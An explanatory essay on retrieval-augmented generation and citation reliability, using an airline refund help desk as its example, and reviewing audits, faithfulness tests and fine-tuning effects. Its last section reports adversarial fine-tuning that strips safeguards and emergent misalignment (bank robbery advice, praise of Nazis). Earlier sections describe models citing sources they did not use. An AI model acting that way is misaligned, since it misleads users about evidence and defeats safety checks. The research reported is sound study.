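A help desk can also support its refusal with a link to the airline's refund policy, which the passenger can read. Systems that do this generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match it to the model's input for the model to answer from. Without those passages, the model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it can state from its weights alone.

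### From documents to citations

Suppose the airline has 300 pages of policies. Its software first splits them into passages of perhaps 200 words, because whole documents cover too many subjects to search well. Splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If one passage contains the rule against refunds after 30 days and the next contains the exception for passengers who were in hospital, the first is misleading on its own.

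The software then builds an index by using an embedding model to turn each passage into an embedding and storing the results. When the passenger asks a question, the software may have a language model reword it as a search query. It then computes an embedding for the query and scores each passage by the dot product of the two embeddings, which is higher when they point in similar directions. It keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, describe this as the dominant design for embedding search. They also say that many systems fetch more passages than they need and then rerank them, typically with a slower model that reads the question and the passage together.

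The best few passages go into the input with the question, the model writes an answer, and the system attaches citations. Each step loses information that the passenger might have wanted:

| Step | What the airline can log | What the passenger usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Split the documents | Where each passage starts and ends | Whether a rule lost its exceptions |
| Build the index | Which version of each document it contains | Missing or outdated documents |
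| Write the query | The exact words of the search | What the software searched for |
| Rank the passages | Every passage's score | Passages that just missed the cut |
| Fill the input | The exact text the model received | Which part of a linked page the model received |
| Generate the answer | The answer and the settings | Whether a sentence came from a passage or from parametric memory |
| Attach citations | Which passage goes with which sentence | Passages the model received but did not cite |

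The airline can fill most of these gaps by keeping good logs, but ordinary logs of the generation step don't record whether a sentence came from a retrieved passage or from the model's training.

### What search products show

Users of public AI search products have no such logs. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, searched responses from July 2026 for any record of pages that a system had retrieved but not cited. (They run a company that sells measurements of these citations.) Perplexity and Gemini both give developers a field that looks like a list of search results, but the answers cited every source in it. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, give only one list of sources. ChatGPT gave separate lists of cited pages and search results, but only 5 of the 604 pages it cited were among the 1,481 visible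 search results, so it can't have chosen its citations from that list alone. Google also says that AI Overviews may run several related searches for one question, and outsiders can't see those either.

Models sometimes answer without searching the web. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their APIs. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of them and Google's gemini-3.5-flash for about 88%, while Perplexity's Sonar always searches. When a model doesn't search, its answer comes from parametric memory, even if the product is known for its citations.

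### Citations written with the answer and citations added later

In some systems the model writes the citations along with the answer. The software labels each passage, and the model is instructed to put the right label after each factual claim. The sample instructions in *CITECHOICE* (2026) allow only labels returned by the search tool. The model can still attach the wrong source, but the software can easily catch an invented label. If the model writes web addresses instead, it can make up a convincing one.

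Other systems finish the answer first and then look for documents that support each sentence. Such a citation can be accurate even though the model never received the document, so it isn't evidence of where the sentence came from. A citation written with the answer is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that the document caused the answer. The user sees the same kind of link in both cases. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two designs that found a consistent trade-off between how many statements have citations and how often the citations are correct.

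### What retrieval can miss

Suppose the search finds the 30-day rule but misses the exemption for hospital patients. The help desk then refuses a valid claim and cites the rule accurately. An auditor who reads the answer and checks only its citation will not notice that a passage is missing. To catch such errors, the airline has to write test questions for which it already knows the relevant passages. It can then measure recall, the share of those passages that the search returns.

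Better training can raise recall, but embedding search has a mathematical limit. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and four documents have arrows of equal length pointing north, east, south and west. A query pointing north-east returns the north and east documents as its top two, but no query can return north and south. The scores of opposite arrows always add up to zero, so north and south have the same total score as east and west. They can't both score higher than the other two.

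Moving the arrows doesn't help, because the top two documents are always neighbours on the circle. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of those pairs are neighbours, so two pairs can never be the top two. Adding a third number to each embedding solves the problem for four documents, but larger collections need more numbers.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose there are *n* documents, each embedding has *d* numbers and a length of one, and every possible set of *k* documents must be the top result for some query. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the set must beat every other document by at least 2*γ*. Then

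number of possible sets of *k* documents ≤ (1 + 1/*γ*)ᵈ

Each set needs its own query, and the required gap in scores keeps these queries at least a certain distance apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into *d* dimensions.

With *γ* at 0.1, embeddings would need at least 6,177 numbers each to be able to return any set of 1,000 documents from a billion, but the largest used in research have about 4,096. For sets of five passages out of 500, which is closer to the airline's case, the minimum is only 11. Real systems need several times the minimum, but that is still far fewer than the largest embeddings have. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that embeddings with the widest possible gap in scores need a length proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). This length grows slowly with the size of the collection, which helps explain why embeddings of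 about 1,000 numbers work for billions of documents.

In practice, the models that produce the embeddings are usually a bigger problem than the limit. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and simple questions such as "who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score. Yet when the researchers optimised the embeddings directly for a version with 46 documents, 12 numbers per embedding were enough. (BM25 has its own weakness. On this smaller version, its score fell by 89% when the documents used synonyms.)

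Wikum and colleagues found the same pattern on 20 datasets. On nearly all of them, the best possible embedding of each question would have achieved a recall of at least 95% with the stored document embeddings. The embeddings that real models computed for new questions rarely reached 50% recall and often fell below 25%. These are demanding tests, and recall improved when the systems returned more documents. Reranking can put the retrieved documents in a better order, but it can't recover one that the first search missed.

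### How auditors score citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement it is cited for. To measure this, an auditor splits an answer into statements and decides whether each cited document entails its statement, meaning that anyone who accepted the document would have to accept the statement. The document itself may be wrong, so a correct citation does not guarantee a true answer.

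Auditors score citations in several ways. Suppose an answer makes four statements and has five citations, three of which support their statements. Its citation accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. If matching each statement with every listed source that supports it would give ten citations, the answer has three of the ten, and its citation thoroughness is 30%. Citation recall is the share of statements that their own citations support. If two of the three supporting citations belong to the same statement, two of the four statements are supported, and citation recall is 50%.

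Most large audits use a language model as the judge because people read slowly. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) needed about 80,000 judgments. People also made 100 of these, and the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a model sorted errors into types and matched the final human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. People don't fully agree with one another on such tasks either.

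Onweller and colleagues list known biases of model judges. The order in which a judge receives items can affect its verdict, and the judge can favour longer answers or text from its own model. A judge may also have access to only part of a page, or to none of it if the page is behind a paywall.

Even unbiased errors distort the results. If a judge accepts 90% of good citations and 20% of bad ones, a system with a true accuracy of 80% scores 76%, and one with a true accuracy of 40% scores 48%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28.

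### Audits of deployed systems

DeepTRACE put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Some were ordinary AI search engines, and others were deep research systems, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Just over half of the questions concerned matters of public debate, and experts in various fields supplied the rest. These are the results for the six systems in the paper's main table:

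| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 40–80% for deep research systems. Its text also puts Gemini's accuracy at 40.3%, which doesn't match the table. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. If 58% of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, a category meant for greetings and other filler. The audit is good evidence that citations often failed in 2025, but its figures for particular systems need caution.

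Some cited pages may never have existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025 (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, April 2026). They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode. They call these rates conservative, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would also count as invented. The problem seems fairly easy to fix, since the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1% when they gave three models a tool for checking links.

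A working link is much easier to produce than a correct citation. Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on research questions. For all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest of all 14 models, at 24%.

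More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. GPT-5.4's share dropped sharply at each end of the range but changed little between 10 and 100 calls, so the figure for any one setting may be unreliable.

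*DRACO* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks that Perplexity drew from its users' requests. Its score for citation quality depends mainly on whether a report cites the primary sources that experts listed. The best system, Perplexity's own, scored 64.6%. Perplexity had an interest in the result. However, it chose requests that seemed to have left users dissatisfied and revised any task on which its system scored above 90%, and both choices should have made the test harder for its own product.

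### Where a research system goes wrong

These audits measure how often citations fail but not why. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues investigated the causes in three open-source deep research systems. In such a system, several programs called agents each run a language model. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can change, or lose its citation, each time it passes from one agent to the next.

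The researchers checked each agent's output against its input. If the citations for a sentence in the final report did not support it, they traced the error to the agent that introduced it. They distinguished four kinds of error: a claim with no basis in the input, a claim based on input that itself had no citation, a missing citation, and citations that covered only part of a claim.

Citation recall was 58.7% for NVIDIA's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than invented claims. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were invented claims, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it.

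Agents that worked on one page at a time did best. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in only 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher agents' notes, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. The gain is not much larger than each score's standard error of about 4 points, but telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information helped by about the same amount.

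This kind of diagnosis requires a full record of what each agent received and wrote. Outsiders don't have that record for commercial products. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that only 38% of 24 automated research systems had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Why the numbers differ so widely

The audits report figures from almost zero to almost 100%, largely because they measure different things. An audit may check whether a link works, leads to the right topic, supports the exact claim or is the best available source, and each standard is harder to meet than the one before.

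The measured rate of support also depends on whether a study counts whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sources failed to fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models, but only about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search. Longer answers are less likely to be fully supported because they contain more statements that need support. If each of ten statements has an independent 90% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported about 35% of the time.

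A system that cites rarely but carefully can have high citation accuracy but very low citation recall, because it leaves many statements uncited. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source systems scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they seldom linked claims to particular sources.

Using a different model as the judge can change every score. On DRACO, the winning system scored 50.4% overall when GPT-5.2 graded the reports and 75.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, although it came first both times. Rankings are less stable between audits. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) placed Perplexity's deep research well ahead of OpenAI's on citation accuracy, while DeepTRACE found the opposite a few months later, after OpenAI had changed its model.

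A company's product can also behave differently from the model it offers developers through a programming interface. In *Sources of Truth*, 19.8% of responses from the programming interfaces had no citations, compared with 7.3% from the products. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, although Perplexity's Sonar ran a search for every request in *Sources of Truth*. An airline that builds its help desk on one of these models can't assume that an audit of the matching product applies to the help desk.

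The same question can produce different sources each time. Mehri and colleagues sent identical requests to Google's AI Overviews on the same day, and the second answer repeated only about two thirds of the pages cited in the first. On average, only about 30% of the websites cited in a pair of ChatGPT answers appeared in both. Comparing systems by asking each question once therefore mixes real differences between them with chance variation.

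Much of the research from autumn 2026 counts citations without checking whether they support the answers. The correctness audits tested older models, so the newest systems may well do better, but the audits don't show that they do.

### What retrieval adds

Even with these error rates, RAG lets readers check a claim against a particular document, which parametric memory can't do. A model without retrieval can produce a reference that looks just as good, but *BizSage* (2026) cites studies in which such models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

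The benefit depends on somebody opening the link. Onweller and colleagues warn that a working link to a relevant page may create a false sense of trust. Few readers will check 100 citations in a research report, but the passenger has a good reason to check and only one rule to read.

The airline's help desk is also easier to make reliable than a general search engine. It uses a small set of documents that the airline controls, so the airline can test whether the search finds the right passages and keep a record of the exact text behind every refusal. When the refund policy changes, the airline can replace the document without retraining the model. The help desk can also show the passenger the relevant passage instead of a link to a 40-page policy. If the passage doesn't mention hospital stays, she still can't tell that an exemption exists, but she can check whether the passage supports the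 help desk's answer.

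## Whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose the passenger opens the link and finds that the airline's policy matches the help desk's answer. The citation is correct, but if the model learned in training that airlines commonly refuse refunds after 30 days, it could have given the same answer with no document in its input.

### Citation faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. Audits of citation correctness do not check the causal condition.

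Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives one document that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or answered from parametric memory and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The user sees the same sentence and the same link either way. A careful reader can notice that something went wrong only if the model instead matches on the word "Berlin" and cites the nightlife document.

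One answer therefore can't settle the question, so researchers change the input, as they do in hint tests.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. Then they copied a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so adding it to a passage shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage.

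The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the doctored passage for the phrase 57% of the time if it had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% if the passage was chosen at random.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure comes from doctored inputs, in the kind of passage where planting worked best, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also can't show that an answer came from memory. A model could take "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and still cite the wrong one because the words match.

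*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

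Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, because a model might have cited the doctored passage anyway. They compared the citation rate with the planted words to the rate without them, and counted only the difference as an effect of planting. These are the results on NQ, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used:

| Passage that received the four words | Citations counted | Rate with the words | Rate without | Difference (points) |
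|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | For the same claim | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | For the same claim | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence | For the same claim | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |

The control makes the 84% rate in the third row less alarming. The researchers had chosen those passages because the answer already cited them, so the rate without planting was 100%.

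For the passages in the first row, the control rate has to be zero. Taking the four words out restores the original input, and the model always chose its most likely token, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. Swapping in a passage from another question might itself cause the model to cite it, so Khan and Bhuyan ran that control separately. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all their models and datasets.

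Planting had an effect of 14.8 points for retrieved but uncited passages on HAGRID and 9.1 on QAMPARI, both of which also use Wikipedia. The rate is about one claim in seven on two of the three Wikipedia-based datasets and one in eleven on the third. On RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers, the effect was only 2.9 points, so a rate from one dataset is evidently a poor guide to a model's behaviour on others.

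The difference between 57% and 14% doesn't show that citations have become more faithful. The control doesn't explain the gap, since it is zero for this kind of passage. Part of the gap comes from which answers each study counted. Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan included every case. If Command R+ cited none of the doctored passages in the answers that were left out, its rate over all cases would be about 36–40%. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the choice of phrase, the search method or the prompt.

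In both experiments, the model could also have cited the doctored passage because it was following instructions. The prompt instructs it to answer from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It doesn't fit the Batman example very well, because "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a plot summary doesn't identify his character in the film.

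They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model. Their rates differed from the original's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points, and the only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally do. But one would expect this result, because an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whichever passage it cites.

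### Changing a fact in the documents

A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the fact in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had followed the passages, and if it gave the original, it had used its memory.

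When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it in 1967. When they dated the start of the medieval Seljuk Empire to 1866, it wrote the correct year, 1037, but cited two passages that contradicted that date.

Among Qwen models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had used its documents.

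These rates depend heavily on how the researchers changed the number. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years out and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years out. A model should reject an absurd date, so the smaller changes give the better estimate. An early version of the test also changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could take 2016 from the title "2016 Summer Olympics" when the text gave 2029, and the test would count that answer as memory. Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

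In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the false date from the passage, the date the model had learned, and a warning that the source might be wrong. This is more useful than either following the passages or ignoring them, because the reader learns what the document says and that it conflicts with what the model learned.

Abbas and colleagues report that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, where a correct citation stays correct wherever the answer came from, but it is an odd explanation for this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from every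 passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, compared with 96.5% of the answers that followed the passages and included a citation. A simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the result is partly evidence that the checking software was poor.

### ContextCite

Changing a number works for a date or a 30-day limit, but the airline may not know which of the many sentences in the input led to a refusal. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, describe a method that gives every sentence a score:

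1. Make a number of random versions of the context, usually 32 or more, in which each sentence has an even chance of being present.
2. For each version, compute the probability *p* that the model would write its original answer.
3. Convert this to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better than probabilities do.
4. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is absent.

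The weight *wᵢ* is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that any one statement depends on only a few sentences. This is why so few versions are needed, such as 32 for a context of 98 sentences in one example.

Suppose sentence A contains the 30-day rule. The model gives its refusal a probability of 0.9 when A is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to −0.8, so A's score is about 3.0. If the model had also learned the rule in training, removing A might lower the probability only to 0.88 and the log-odds to 2.0, so A's score would be 0.2.

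The low score shows only that the model would probably have given the same answer without sentence A. The model may still have used the sentence, even though its memory could have supplied the same rule, just as a driver may follow the road signs on a route she knows by heart.

A sentence can also get a low score because another passage repeats it, as with duplicate web pages in training data attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to work less well then, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that methods of this kind fail when the context contains repetition. A score can also be misleadingly low when one part of the answer follows from an earlier part. A model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year hardly affects the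 age.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether context attribution scores can distinguish information a model already knows from new information. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked questions with a context that mixed passages from that collection and another. They tried to sort the passages by origin using scores from ContextCite and three other methods. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

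Trinh and colleagues also criticize the methods because their rankings of the passages changed considerably after fine-tuning. I think this criticism is less fair. The scores measure whether the answer depended on a passage, not whether the passage is relevant, so they should change once the model has learned what the passage says.

Abbas and colleagues found a better signal by comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents. Its AUC averaged 0.79 over six models, while ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. But the better signal mainly detects whether the model already knew the number. Qwen2.5-7B could supply the original number without any documents in 220 cases, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from a single unaltered run whether a model used information from a document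 when it already knew that information.

A high ContextCite score for a sentence is still useful evidence that the answer depended on it. When a malicious instruction hidden in the context had worked, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The analysis takes about 32 times as much computing as the answer itself, though the runs can happen in parallel. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs would be enough. ContextCite also needs the probability of a given answer, which many closed models don't provide.

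### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the part of the computation that decides whether to cite. They used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model received either a document that stated the answer, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or a similar sentence about something else. Its instructions were to cite the document only if it had used it. The researchers copied activations between the two runs and measured how strongly the model then favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

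Much of the decision to cite the document depended on matching names. Activations at the word "Uganda" in the question carried information about whether the same name had appeared in the document, and changing those activations was enough to restore or remove the citation. Layers 10 to 20 then combined this information with other signals. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

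The researchers could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. When they increased the strength of the components they had identified by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations were restored. This supports their view that the model's decision to cite can be made in parallel with its answer instead of following from it.

However, the experiment tested only one fairly small model, on one short document at a time, with questions about single facts. It also made name matching an unusually good strategy, because the irrelevant document was about a different subject. A document about Uganda that didn't mention the capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing. Still, their result fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words could move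 a citation.

### When a supporting source is enough

Many readers may not care where an answer came from as long as the cited source supports it. A doctor may give a colleague a dose from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference is right. The passenger mainly needs to know whether the rule is in the policy and applies to her, and a correct citation lets her check both. I think this objection is right for anyone who can read and judge the source.

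A reader's check of a citation is less convincing when the reader can't judge the source. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of legal and medical documents, which may be too complex for a simple check. A reader may then take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. Correct citations can also hide disagreement among sources. If four retrieved passages contradict the model's answer and one agrees, a model that answers from memory and then looks for support will cite the one that agrees, and a reader who checks that passage will find that it supports the answer.

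The airline also has reason to care because its documents change. Suppose it extends the refund period from 30 days to 60. A model that follows the policy will start accepting claims made on day 45, but one that answers from memory may keep refusing them. While the limit was 30 days, both models gave the same answers with the same correct citations, so an audit of citations would not have revealed the difference.

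The airline can test for this without access to the model's weights. It can take the stored input for the passenger's 45-day claim, change the limit from 30 days to 50 everywhere it appears, including headings, and run the model several times. If the refusals stop, the answer depended on the policy text. If they continue, the cause is probably the model's memory or something else in the input, such as the system prompt.

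### Training models to cite what they use

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the idea of removing context into a training reward. Let *r* be a statement in the answer, *C* the whole context and *E* the sentences that the model cites for *r*. Then

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the context does not. Suppose the help desk cites the 30-day rule, and its refusal has a probability of 0.8 given only that sentence and 0.3 given the rest of the context. The reward is then log(0.8/0.3), or about 1.0. If the help desk cites a sentence about baggage instead, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.9, which gives a reward of about −1.5.

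The researchers had a model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also fine-tuned the model to prefer such citations. Together, these steps raised its citation score on a set of long-document tasks from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. The score combines how fully the citations support the statements with how many of the citations are relevant.

The citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer. On one dataset, a model fine-tuned on them directly learned to cite too much, and its score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When the researchers padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones, the score rose to 71.5.

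GPT-4o judged only whether the cited text supported each statement, so these gains show that the citations became more correct but are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Choosing among ten citations leaves the statement unchanged, so that step can't make a model take its answer from the documents. The reward also becomes almost useless when the model already knows the answer. If the refusal has a probability of 0.9 with only the cited sentence and 0.88 without it, the reward is 0.02, and citing a different sentence would barely change it. Trinh and colleagues warn about this problem in SelfCite.

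Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tried, penalising a model during training whenever its citation moves to a passage with planted words. Their test always puts the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray phrases there, without relying any more on its documents. A developer who used this penalty would need a different test, such as changing dates in the passages, to find out whether the model had learned to cite what it used.

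## What fine-tuning changes and what can be recovered from it

If the airline extends the refund period in its policy but the help desk keeps refusing claims, the airline's fine-tuning may be the cause. A model trained on thousands of transcripts from when the 30-day rule applied can keep following that rule because it is encoded in the model's weights. The airline has the transcripts, and with an open-weight model it can also list every weight that changed, but it can't tell from either which behaviours changed.

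### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight and produces a second model file as large as the first. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on called an adapter.

Most of a model's weights belong to large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where a layer would normally multiply its input *x* by a matrix *W*, LoRA uses

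*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as *W*. Their product, *BA*, is the same size as *W*, so the adapter can change every number in *W*, but each row of changes is a weighted sum of the 32 rows of *A*. The developer can distribute the adapter as a separate file or add *BA* to *W* permanently.

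Anyone who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to get every change. The changes are no easier to interpret than the weights, partly because each training example has a tiny effect on a vast number of weights, as Li, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). An adapter changes a layer's output by *BAx*, which depends on the input *x* and may be zero for one message and large for another. To find out how the model's behavior changed, people have to run it, and they can't try every possible message.

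### Why documents about the base model may no longer hold

A developer's system card reports tests of the model as released. If an airline then fine-tunes that model, the card's description of the pretraining data still applies, but its test results may not.

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an attack that deliberately removes safeguards by adding just ten examples to harmless data. The examples give the model a new identity, and it then answers dangerous questions it would have refused.

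The airline therefore needs to repeat the safety tests on its own version. Fine-tuning on data about refunds can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refunds, so the tests need to cover more than that subject.

### Narrow data with broad effects

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Models trained on the same insecure code also seemed not to do it if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

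The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is probably the better guide to how common the problem was.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Someone who read the car advice could see that it was wrong but would be unlikely to predict the bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. In *Do Emergent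 Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

Fine-tuning on insecure code makes only some models broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B became broadly misaligned both times. The effect was stronger in larger models, and both of these have at least 235 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four model families it tested, but its Qwen models were also very large and the other two were GPT models.

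The broad misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable. Stopping early prevented the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse it.

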